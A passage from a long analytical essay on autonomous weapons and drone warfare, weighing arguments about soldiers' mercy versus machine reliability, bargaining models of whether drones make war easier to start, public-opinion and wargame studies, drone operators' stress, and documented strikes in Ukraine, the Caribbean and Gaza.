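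In later work, Heyns put more weight on the target's experience. He argued that a person facing a robot has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The argument holds even if such appeals never work, so it does not depend on casualty figures. But this also makes it less attractive, because it is hard to see what a victim gains from being able to make an appeal that is certain to fail.

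Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives examples of mercy that did make a difference, in which a soldier had a clear shot at an enemy he could lawfully kill. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, didn't fire at a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, watched an Austrian light a cigarette and found he couldn't shoot. He offered the shot to his corporal, who also refused. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view, and after a discussion they scared him off. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, but he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

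These stories can't be used to estimate how often soldiers show this kind of mercy, because Walzer selected them and the soldiers wrote them down because such moments were unusual. But they suggest the conditions for it. The soldier could see one particular man doing something ordinary, had time to look, and was not under fire at that moment.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus built an argument on what these soldiers did. An enemy is a person with one life, and sparing him can be good even if the law permits killing him. Someone present at the moment of the attack can change his mind, but someone who launched an autonomous weapon hours earlier no longer can. Leveringhaus concludes that a person should stay at the point where the force is applied, to keep "the freedom not to pull the trigger". He would object even to a robot that followed the law perfectly, because it could still have killed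 Orwell's man, who was a lawful target.

Leveringhaus admits that mercy would sometimes be wrong, for instance towards a militia on its way to commit a massacre. The freedom he wants to protect also lets people pull the trigger when they shouldn't. His argument therefore also depends on people using this freedom well often enough to justify the risk, and he has no figures to show that they do.

Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro rely less on mercy. Sparrow argues that even in war we owe our enemies respect as persons, and that this requires some relationship between the killer and the killed, which a machine can't have. But he allows that we could treat the robot as a tool, in which case the relationship is between the victim and the officer who sent it. That concession undermines most of his argument, because an officer sends every weapon. He also accepts that there would be a strong case for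 a robot that killed fewer civilians, whatever else was wrong with it. Asaro argues that the laws of war presuppose human agents and explicitly require them to use compassion and judgement. The laws do leave a lot to judgement, but Heller is right that no rule obliges a soldier to spare an able-bodied enemy who hasn't surrendered.

### Heller's exhausted recruit

Heller thinks the critics are comparing robots with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and reliably acts on his conclusions. Heller therefore changes the story about the toy guns. The soldier is now a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend killed. Noisy fighting surrounds him, and the boys are fifteen. He will kill them unless he reads the mother's face correctly, realises that the boys are playing, concludes that they aren't taking part in the fighting,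 and lowers his rifle in time.

Heller supports this with a long review of psychological research. Some of the results are striking.

- In one study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom they couldn't positively identify as combatants.
- Police officers in a state of high anxiety made almost twice as many mistakes as calm ones, and shot up to one surrendering suspect in five.
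- Participants in American experiments mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. US military cadets made a similar mistake after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.
- Students who were holding a gun were more likely to think that a man in a picture was holding one too.
- Experienced naval officers judging whether aircraft were hostile showed the same biases as trainees.

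Training doesn't seem to reduce bias much. Telling people about their biases has little effect, and the techniques that work take time that soldiers in combat don't have.

Heller thinks human control over autonomous weapons would fail for the same reasons. Supervisors get tired and stressed too. They may also trust the machine too much or too little, or be inattentive when they suddenly need to act. Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people decide beforehand what a weapon may attack and test whether it can do so lawfully. They could make these decisions rested, with time to argue, and far from the fighting.

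Heller answers that the argument from respect would also rule out weapons nobody objects to. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, homes in on any submarine within range, and the crew that launches it doesn't pick which. Gunners and bomber crews rarely know whom they are killing either. Heller says that in all these cases people have decided to kill, and the weapon carries out their decision.

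Heller says compassion can't prevent mistakes, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also points to 20 places where armed groups were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers obey criminal orders much more often than they refuse them. A robot could refuse every time, and in Arkin's design nobody could alter the rules taken from the laws of war without special permission from two key-holders. Soldiers who show mercy to the enemy can also harm their own side. The sergeant at Anzio was annoyed with his men because the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller says that if enough soldiers held back like this, their side would lose, and it might be the side defending itself.

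Heller is convincing about soldiers. His review makes it hard to keep assuming that a human at the scene will notice the mother's fear. But several steps in his argument from there to his conclusion are weak.

His experiments compare tired or frightened people with people in better condition, not with autonomous weapons. Even in their impaired state, 41 per cent of the Norwegian cadets would not follow the order, whereas a robot with no rule against it would have fired every time.

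Heller is also too quick to say that compassion can't prevent mistakes. The participants who shot unarmed Black men could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but they needed less certainty to shoot when he was Black. If prejudice can lower the certainty a person requires, compassion can presumably raise it, and a soldier who hates the thought of killing a child will take a second look. Much mercy may take this form, though nobody would record it as mercy.

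The count of massacres has a similar problem. One can't work out how often soldiers refused orders from the number of mass graves, because refused orders usually leave no evidence. Calmer soldiers also wouldn't have prevented many of those massacres, since the people responsible wanted the civilians dead and would have used robots to kill them if they had had any. Arkin's two keys would offer little protection if the people giving the order held both.

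Heller plays down a drawback of certification. The people who certify a weapon are calm partly because they work far from the fighting and before it starts, so they also know nothing about the street where the weapon will be used. Heller concedes that in some situations, like the one with the toy guns, only a human would get it right, but he doubts that the human usually will.

### Killing without anger

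In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz dispute a premise that Arkin and Heller share, that atrocities come mainly from people losing control of themselves. They argue that people committed some of the worst atrocities calmly.

Renic and Schwarz begin with the Boer War, in which the British under Kitchener swept the countryside for guerrillas in drives organised like a shooting party. The British measured success by the weekly "bag" and cleared out women and children along with everything else that might feed the enemy. In the Nazi camps, the SS sorted prisoners by coloured triangles on their uniforms, and the regime adopted methods that spared the killers from killing face to face. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, who had come from the Ford Motor Company, ran the war by numbers, above all the count of enemy dead. This gave troops a reason to kill anyone who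 might pass for an enemy, which included almost any farmer in a conical hat. Renic and Schwarz stress that they don't consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide, but they think a similar process operates in all these cases to very different degrees.

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in the 1970s how ordinary moral inhibitions weaken. Authorisation lets people hand responsibility to whoever gave the order. Routine breaks the killing into small technical jobs, so people have to ask less often whether to do it. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside the rules that protect people. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators tend to defer to a computer they don't understand, their work shrinks to procedure, and the target becomes a pattern in the data that resembles others labelled "enemy".

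This seriously weakens Arkin's case. If people can commit atrocities without anger, removing anger won't eliminate atrocities. The governor wouldn't have helped in Vietnam if the army had defined the enemy as loosely in the software as it did in the field, because every shot would have passed its checks.

But the history is also a problem for the critics. People ran all these systems, and nearly all of them were capable of mercy. Thousands of guards, clerks and drivers kept the camps working. The Nazis' preference for killing at a distance suggests that horror sometimes hindered the killing, but also that a determined state could organise the work to avoid it. Anger and cold calculation can also work together. Under a body-count quota, soldiers know that their commanders want kills, and a platoon that has just lost men to a mine may be eager to kill.

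Renic and Schwarz reply that people often fail to show restraint, but a machine lacks even the capacity for it. That is true of mercy in Orwell's sense but not obviously true of restraint in general, since Arkin's governor holds its fire whenever the rules don't cover a situation, which few armies have gotten their infantry to do.

### The reply to Heller

Schwarz and Renic (2025) answered Heller directly in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, saying that they know of no critic whose argument depends on humans in war being mostly good. They add that flawed people wrote the laws of war for flawed people, and that the critics' concern is that a machine does not understand what a life is worth. Their reply is only partly fair to Heller. It may be true of the argument from respect, but Human Rights Watch did rest its case on a soldier who correctly understands what he is looking at.

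Their other, stronger charge is that Heller compares real soldiers with ideal robots, after complaining that his opponents compare real robots with ideal soldiers. His evidence that machines can recognise objects as well as people do includes a claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy from a Chinese company that sorts photographs of consumer goods. He also cites a figure of nearly 95 per cent for telling real guns from fake ones, which comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels.

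Even if such a figure held up in a war, most of the people the system flagged could be civilians, just as most missile alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 10 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, a system that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly will flag 9 or 10 fighters and about 50 civilians. Heller himself warns that soldiers ignore base rates like this. A soldier with the same accuracy would flag as many civilians, but would take weeks to work through a district that a machine could scan in an afternoon.

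Schwarz and Renic also borrow the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. They want to judge military AI by how armies use it, including how fast. They report that an officer using one American targeting system could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. They reject Heller's torpedo example because the torpedo could only look for submarines, whereas the newer systems would choose among people on much vaguer grounds.

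Some of their technical objections will soon be out of date. They list poor image quality, bad weather and a shortage of training footage, and accept that better data and hardware will solve part of the problem. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers an article of faith. That seems a little strong, since the forecast could be tested, though nobody has done so yet.

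### Anger and mercy are separate quantities

Replacing soldiers with machines changes both the number of people killed out of anger, which Arkin's supporters focus on, and the number spared out of mercy, which his critics focus on. We can infer very little about one number from the other.

Take 1,000 encounters between soldiers and people whom the law protects. Let *A* be the number of people the soldiers kill out of anger or panic, and *E* the number they kill through honest mistakes. Let *M* be the number they spare although their orders, or their army's definition of an enemy, would have had them shoot. A machine that follows the same orders and definitions kills those *M* people, plus *E*′ people through mistakes of its own. Replacing the soldiers then changes the number of deaths by

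*M* − *A* + (*E*′ − *E*).

The table uses invented numbers to compare two wars in which soldiers behave equally badly but differ in how often they show mercy.

| Deaths per 1,000 encounters | Mercy is rare | Mercy is common |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers kill out of anger or panic | 8 | 8 |
| Soldiers kill by mistake | 12 | 12 |
| **Soldiers' total** | **20** | **20** |
| Machines kill by mistake | 12 | 12 |
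| Machines kill people whom soldiers would have spared | 3 | 15 |
| **Machines' total** | **15** | **27** |

The machines save 5 lives in one war and cause 7 additional deaths in the other. The Army's questionnaire would have given the same results in both wars, because the troops mistreated people equally often.

The size of *M* depends heavily on the orders. In an army that defines its targets carefully and means to obey the law, few civilians need a soldier's mercy, so Arkin's argument looks strong. If the government wants the civilians dead, removing anger does almost nothing to protect them, and refusal by the people with the weapons is one of the few obstacles left. Heller has the first case in mind and Renic and Schwarz mostly have the second, which may explain why each side finds the other unrealistic.

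An army can also remove either trait without the other. It could reduce panic without losing mercy by resting its units more often, or by sending a robot to take the dangerous first look while a person decides whether to shoot. Conversely, an officer who is furious at having just lost twenty men can choose the targets for machines that feel no anger.

The two traits probably aren't independent. A soldier who has just seen a friend die is likely to be both more violent and less merciful. If so, machines would help most when they replace exhausted, grieving units, which already show little mercy, and least when they replace calm, disciplined ones.

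### What somebody would have to count

Armies investigate shootings. They seldom investigate a decision not to shoot, so *M* is almost entirely unknown. Several kinds of data would help.

- **Encounters in which nobody fired.** Recordings from checkpoints, patrols and drones would show how often soldiers had permission to shoot and didn't. Later information would sometimes reveal whether the person they spared was a fighter.
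- **The same unit before and after a loss.** Comparing the harm a unit does to civilians in the weeks before and after a comrade's death would give a better estimate of *A* than a questionnaire, especially if researchers allowed for changes in the fighting. A neighbouring unit that had lost nobody could serve as a comparison.
- **Replays.** Researchers could give the same recorded situations, with the same orders, to soldiers and to the software. The cases where the software would fire and the soldiers wouldn't are the ones that matter for *M*. Tired soldiers should take part as well as rested ones, and soldiers should have the same cameras as the machine, since otherwise the test would partly measure the value of a good camera.
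- **Refused orders.** An anonymous survey could ask troops whether they had ever declined to fire on someone, and why, alongside the questions that the Army asked in 2006.

Soldiers in a replay would not fear death, and that fear is a large part of what Arkin wanted to remove, so replays would probably make soldiers seem to behave better than they do in combat. Recordings can't show why a soldier held his fire, and he may have been scared or bored rather than kind. Interviews soon afterwards would help a little.

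Data cannot settle which deaths to count. Orwell's man and the German at Anzio were lawful targets. If the test is obedience to the law, which is Heller's standard, mercy towards enemy soldiers like them does not count. If the test is how many people die, each man spared counts as a life saved, minus anyone he later killed.

The calculation also covers only deaths per encounter. An army that killed fewer civilians in each encounter could still kill more overall by fighting more often, and Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. If machines spare a government's own soldiers and kill fewer foreign civilians, he argues, the government has two fewer reasons not to go to war.

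## Whether war becomes easier to start when fewer soldiers are at risk (2001–2026)

Heller's objection is about governments rather than robots. If voters hate losing soldiers, as Kant assumed, a government that can send machines needs less reason to fight than one that expects heavy losses. The worry became practical from 2002, as the United States began using armed drones, which could be shot down without killing an American, against militants in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere.

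Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, feared that politicians who could avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter" would take war less seriously (quoted in Walsh and Schulzke, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, 2018). UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, warns more cautiously that armed drones may lower the threshold for using force by making it seem low-risk.

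### What cheaper force does to a bargain

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight at all, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. He showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a risky and destructive war.

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 in lives, money and damage. A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more. B can expect 40 − 15 = 25, so it should let A have up to 75. If A replaces its soldiers with drones and its losses fall to 3, the figures change as follows.

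| | A sends soldiers | A sends drones |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost of war | 15 | 3 |
| What A expects from war | 45 | 57 |
| What B expects from war | 25 | 25 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 45 to 75 | 57 to 75 |

The range has shrunk from 30 to 18, the sum of what the two sides would lose by fighting, but it still contains settlements both prefer to war. If A held 50, it had nothing to gain by attacking before, but now it does. B can see this too, and it does better to hand over another 7 than to fight. A's lower losses from using force, by themselves, get it more territory without a war or any deaths, though this may be very unjust to B.

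A war starts only if something keeps the two governments from finding or trusting a settlement. Fearon thought rational governments face essentially two such obstacles. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

Suppose B has private information about how much it would suffer in a war. B would let A have up to 75 if its losses would be 15, but only up to 65 if they would be 5. A thinks the two equally likely, and can't find out by asking because B would claim the lower losses even if the higher figure were true. A can demand 65, which B will accept either way, or gamble on 75 and fight if B refuses.

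With soldiers, the gamble is worth 60 (half of 75 plus half of 45), so A makes the safe demand of 65. With drones, the gamble is worth 66 (half of 75 plus half of 57), so A takes it. The chance of war rises from zero to 50 per cent, although neither side wants the territory more than before.

The drones make this difference only if A puts the chance that B is weak between about 44 and 67 per cent. Above that range A gambles even with soldiers, and below it A plays safe even with drones. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

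A rival that is growing stronger creates the commitment problem. Suppose B is rearming, so that A's chance of winning will fall from 60 per cent now to 48 per cent next year. B can promise not to demand new terms once it is stronger, but nobody can enforce that promise. This example assumes that the two would settle next year at the middle of the new range, and it ignores any benefit A gets in the meantime. If A fights with soldiers, it can expect 45 from attacking now and 48 from waiting, so it waits. Drones raise those figures to 57 and 54, so it attacks.

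The model therefore supports a limited form of the worry. Putting fewer soldiers at risk makes war more likely when governments are already uncertain about each other or afraid of the future, as they usually are in a serious crisis. But the fall from 15 to 3 is invented, and a real fall would be that large only if the fear of losing soldiers accounted for most of what held governments back.

### How much casualties matter to the public

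John Mueller's study of Korea and Vietnam found that American support dropped sharply after the first losses and then more slowly as deaths mounted. Many writers saw the same drop in support in Somalia, where the United States decided to withdraw after eighteen of its soldiers died in a single battle. But Burk found that support had already fallen before the battle, according to Walsh and Schulzke's review of this research. The review also cites Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, who found that people mind casualties but care more about whether a war is justified and likely to succeed. Losses can even prolong a war. Boettcher and Cobb argue that many Americans backed staying in Iraq so that the soldiers already killed wouldn't have died in vain.

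Most of these studies compare casualty figures with polls taken during a war, so they are poor evidence about wars that never began. If a government stays at peace because it fears casualties, there are no casualty figures or wartime polls to compare. Kosovo in 1999 is a partial exception. NATO fought there without ground troops in the hope of losing nobody, so fear of casualties clearly shaped how it fought, though it didn't keep NATO out of the war.

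Lacking real wars to compare, Walsh and Schulzke used hypothetical ones. In one experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and another 1,202 recruited online read a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. Each reader was randomly assigned a version in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Readers then rated the plan on a seven-point scale.

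In the representative sample, the odds that a reader gave the plan the fullest support were 28 per cent lower when it used paratroopers instead of drones. If 40 per cent of readers fully supported a drone strike, for example, about 32 per cent would fully support sending paratroopers. Readers expected many more American casualties from the ground attack but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, which suggests that casualties explain the difference. The drone story included a statement that no American would be at risk, but another experiment in the book left such information out and produced a similar pattern.

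Support didn't differ measurably between drones and crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke attribute this to decades of American air superiority, in which enemies have rarely shot down a pilot. If they are right, much of any restraint that came from fear of casualties had disappeared before drones arrived, at least against enemies without serious air defences.

The aim of the war mattered too. A larger experiment combined the three kinds of attack with four aims, making twelve versions of the story, each read by about 300 people. Replacing drones with ground troops cut support by 15 to 20 percentage points when the aim was to protect oil tankers, save a friendly government from rebels or stop atrocities, but by only about half as much when it was to fight terrorism. Casualties therefore seem to restrain the public most in wars it considers optional, so drones would remove more restraint in those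 wars. Even so, about 20 to 40 per cent of readers opposed the drone strikes.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested whether drones make people careless about peaceful alternatives. Participants read a story in which militants threatened a bridge in Iraq and the defence secretary privately said that the alternatives to an American attack were either likely or unlikely to work. Alternatives that were likely to work lowered support for drone strikes by about as much as for other kinds of attack, which suggests that drones did not make readers indifferent to the alternatives. However, the alternatives were airdropping weapons to Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops, so readers were choosing who should fight. They might treat a choice between war and a negotiated compromise differently.

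*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) weakened Walsh's earlier finding. Participants in such experiments may take the use of drones as a sign that the ground is especially dangerous. McDonald and Walsh therefore ran three new experiments in which the weather decided whether the United States used drones or troops, so participants could not infer anything about the conflict from the choice. Support no longer differed between drones and troops. A small effect may still exist, but this result is a reason not to assume that drones make wars much more popular.

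Casualties can also restrain a government because its leaders fear a public backlash, even when that fear is exaggerated. Several studies in Walsh and Schulzke's review suggest that officials overestimate how badly the public will react to losses. A president who does so will be warier of sending troops than public opinion warrants, and using drones instead would remove that fear. Survey experiments on voters would not detect this effect.

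### Autonomous weapons

Surveys suggest that people see remote and autonomous weapons differently, even though both spare the crew and should, by the casualty argument, get equal support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, and removing human oversight lowered support more for lethal systems than for non-lethal ones. But average support for autonomous lethal force was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, so people seem uneasy about such weapons but not firmly against them.

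That unease could partly offset the appeal of a war without casualties. But the nine-country survey asked about technology in general, and people may answer differently when they read that their own soldiers will otherwise die. *AI on the Battlefield* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that those who saw more competition from other countries were also more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, but it fits the suspicion that people object less when they feel threatened.

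Experiments are beginning to separate these effects. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on representative American samples. They varied how much the machine decides and asked about support for force and about blame when a mistake kills civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a study in several countries, warns that earlier experiments used mostly American respondents and often terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. The same warning applies to most of the drone research.

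The most useful experiment on willingness to start wars would offer people the same war fought with soldiers, remote weapons or autonomous weapons, along with the option of not fighting. Comparing soldiers with remote weapons would measure the effect of casualties, and comparing remote with autonomous weapons would measure any added discomfort about letting a machine choose its targets.

### When somebody shoots down the drone

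Risking fewer soldiers may make it easier to start a fight and also easier not to escalate one. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) opens with these two cases. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in wargames.

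He divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The scenario was the same for every team, except that the aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four people aboard killed.

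None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending a strike would be exactly the three that had lost crews is 1 in 35. Seven games is a small number, but the players' conversations support the same conclusion. "We are not going to war over a Predator", one drone team agreed, and an Army officer on that team joked about where to bury the survivors. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off".

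After the attack, the drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and they proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. He also surveyed 158 American officers. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so grief for dead comrades can't be the whole explanation.

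Donald Trump reasoned similarly in 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. He said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States replied with a cyberattack. This evidence is valuable because it comes from a president responding to a real loss, although presidents have many reasons for backing away from a war with Iran and don't always give the main one.

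If states expect milder retaliation for shooting down drones, they will shoot down more of them, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. Governments are also more willing to send drones into a dispute, as he explains in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The total risk of war depends on how many more incidents drones cause and how much less likely each one is to lead to war. If drones tripled the number of incidents but made each one a fifth as likely to lead to war, the risk would fall by 40 per cent. If they made each one only half as likely to do so, it would rise by 50 per cent. Nobody has measured either quantity outside a game.

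Some players also preferred sending a crewed B-2 bomber to sending a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked to send both. In Fearon's terms, risking a crew proves resolve because a bluffing government would be reluctant to do the same. A state with only machines to send would have to prove its resolve some other way, and its rival would be more likely to misjudge it.

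All the players were American, and most were serving or had served in the military. Chinese or Russian officers might respond differently, and so might elected politicians, who have to consider voters.

### The costs that remain

A lower threshold isn't always bad. Walsh and Schulzke cite Brunstetter and Braun, who argue that drones make small wars easier but big ones less likely, because they help states avoid cycles of escalation. If a government would otherwise have invaded, a drone campaign may save many lives. Some uses of force are also worth making easier. The United States used drones in Libya in 2011, for example, when American officials believed that Gaddafi would massacre civilians if they did nothing. But it is hard to know whether a government would have invaded or done nothing without a particular strike, and the government that ordered it will naturally say it would have invaded.

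The country under attack still loses people, whatever the attacker sends. In the bargaining example, B's loss from war stays at 15 and makes up most of the remaining bargaining range, so B still has good reason to settle. Deaths in the country under attack may also trouble the attacker's public. *Too brutal for war*, an experiment that varied the details of military strikes presented to an American sample, found that expected civilian casualties influenced support for a strike more than its effectiveness did.

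Machines also cost money, and factories have to replace the ones that are lost. Lin-Greenberg puts the price of a Predator at just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for the comparable crewed plane, so a state can afford to lose several. But he expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with a small fleet. And if the enemy can retaliate against cities, power stations or shipping, sparing soldiers removes only part of the harm a state risks by going to war.

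Most of the wars imagined in the surveys were against enemies who couldn't do much of that. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used enormous numbers of remote weapons, yet their casualties still run into the hundreds of thousands. Soldiers still have to hold the trenches, and drones have made that more dangerous. Some drone crews are in danger too. Reed watched the fighting from a dugout a few kilometres behind the line, whereas American drone pilots could work from another continent.

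The war in Ukraine is a better test of whether drones make fighting bloodless than of whether they make wars easier to start. Russia invaded mainly with soldiers and kept fighting after terrible losses, so fear of casualties can't have restrained its government very much, and drones had less restraint to remove. The argument that wars become easier to start when fewer soldiers are at risk applies best to governments that have to answer to voters for the dead.

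It also applies to governments that only think their soldiers will be safe, which is why UNIDIR's word "impression" matters. Suppose A believes that drones have cut its losses from war to 3, but B also has drones, and A's true losses would still be 15. B offers A a share of 50. A refuses and goes to war because it expects to get 57 from fighting, when fighting is really worth 45 to it.

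## Killing from a distance and by machines that choose their targets (2001–2026)

A government that replaces soldiers with drones usually still has somebody deciding when to fire. When the United States first attacked with an armed Predator drone, over Afghanistan in October 2001, the drone's operators were in America and in no danger. Since then armies have moved people further from the killing. Officers now approve targets that software has proposed, and some drones choose what to hit after losing contact with their operators. Distance removes the operator's fear almost at once, but mercy and doubt can last longer because they only require someone who can see the target and has time to think.

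### What killing by camera does to the crew

The soldiers in Walzer's stories spared an enemy when they could watch him doing something ordinary and nobody was shooting at them. Predator drone crews are often in that position. If safety and a clear view were enough to produce mercy, these crews should show more of it than almost any earlier soldiers.

Nobody has published a count of how often they do. Researchers have mostly studied how the work harms the crews. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to Predator and Reaper crews based in the United States. About half replied, 1,084 people in all, and 47 of them had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) surveyed operators who had witnessed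 at least one traumatic event on duty.

| Group | Share with PTSD |
|---|---|
| Drone operators, 2014 survey | 4.3% |
| Drone operators who had witnessed a traumatic event, 2019 survey | 6.15% |
| Drone operators, according to medical records | under 1% |
| Troops returning from deployment | 10–18% |

The two surveys used different editions of the diagnostic manual and different groups of operators, so they don't show that the problem was growing. A questionnaire also can't replace a diagnosis. But airmen may hide symptoms from a doctor who could stop them flying, so the medical records probably miss some cases.

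Much of the crews' distress seems to come from their working conditions. In the 2014 survey, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria, as were those who had spent more than two years in the job. In an earlier study, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots described high stress, which the researchers linked more often to long, erratic shifts than to combat.

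The 2019 survey contains better evidence that crews see their victims as people. Operators were more likely to have PTSD symptoms if they had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, or felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death, a pattern that tiredness alone wouldn't explain.

Studies of other forces report less distress. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress symptoms* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports that 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had watched battles on their screens, had average depression and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses the Army's medical and personnel records. A review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue,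 Sun and colleagues, 2026), cites it as evidence that drone operators develop PTSD less often than combat troops.

PTSD may be the wrong thing to measure in drone operators. Doctors developed the diagnosis largely around danger and horror, whereas a drone operator may suffer mainly from moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame over something he did or failed to prevent. Xue and colleagues report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, although their rates of PTSD may not differ. The evidence is still thin. *Stress among UAV Operators* (2014) reported that little research showed drone pilots to be more or less prone to combat stress than other troops. The US defence act for 2026 ordered a new study of PTSD and moral injury in drone crews, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

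Even a good measure of moral injury would only describe how people feel after a killing, when guilt can no longer prevent it. An operator's guilt over killing a bystander may make him hesitate next time, or it may make him leave, so that the air force replaces him with someone who feels less. The 2014 questionnaire covered symptoms, working hours and personal details, so it can't show whether distressed crews held their fire more often.

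### Prisoners at Bakhmut and civilians at Kherson

Some drone crews have shown mercy. In May 2023 a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, was trapped in a trench near Bakhmut with Ukrainian drones above him, and gestured to one that he wanted to surrender. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. Ukraine had already published instructions for surrendering to a drone. The crew may have pitied Anitin, but their army also had a reason to want him alive, because Ukraine could exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers.

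Russian drone pilots around Kherson had an equally good view of their victims. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that the pilots had attacked civilians for months on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro. They chased people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and struck ambulances that came for the wounded. The commission counted nearly 150 civilians killed and hundreds injured since July 2024, and concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

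The live video was central to the commission's reasoning, because a pilot who follows a cyclist down a street can't easily claim to have mistaken him for a military vehicle. Fear doesn't explain the attacks either, since a cyclist was no threat to a pilot across the river. Individual pilots may have hated Ukrainians, but the attacks went on for so long and over such a large area that the commission inferred a coordinated policy. The attacks are more like the organised, dispassionate killing that Renic and Schwarz describe than like a soldier losing control.

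Around Kherson, Russian Telegram channels posted footage of the attacks with approving comments. Recording soldiers' behaviour did not discourage crimes there, although Arkin had hoped it would.

A strike in the Caribbean suggests that more time doesn't guarantee mercy either. NextShark's *Military lawyer's role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny* summarises an investigation by The Intercept into an American attack on a boat on 2 September 2025. The first strike capsized the boat and left two men clinging to the wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley consulted a military lawyer and then authorised more missiles, which killed both men. The episode took about 45 minutes, and nobody disputes that the people giving the orders were safe and had time to think. Five people briefed on the operation said the men seemed to be waving at the aircraft to surrender or ask for help. Bradley reportedly told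 members of Congress that the lawyer had considered the second strike lawful and that nobody in the room had objected. This account is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources. Lawyers disagree about whether the men's gestures counted as surrender.

A screen therefore helps people who already want to spare someone. It gives them time and a clear view, and it removes the danger that might otherwise make them shoot too soon. It does little to restrain people whose commanders want the victims dead. The victim also can't look back at the pilot, and Collins thinks that looking back inhibits violence.

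Fear has meanwhile increased for the people under the drones. Xue and colleagues describe soldiers who live under constant surveillance and the threat of sudden attack, and who feel helpless because they can't see where an attack will come from. Du Picq's soldiers could run when they had had enough, but a soldier on foot can't outrun a drone. Fear may still end a fight by making soldiers surrender, but only if the drone's operator lets them.

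### Lavender and the time it takes to approve a target

A person who approves an attack using a decision-support system may never see the target. The best-known example of such a system is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

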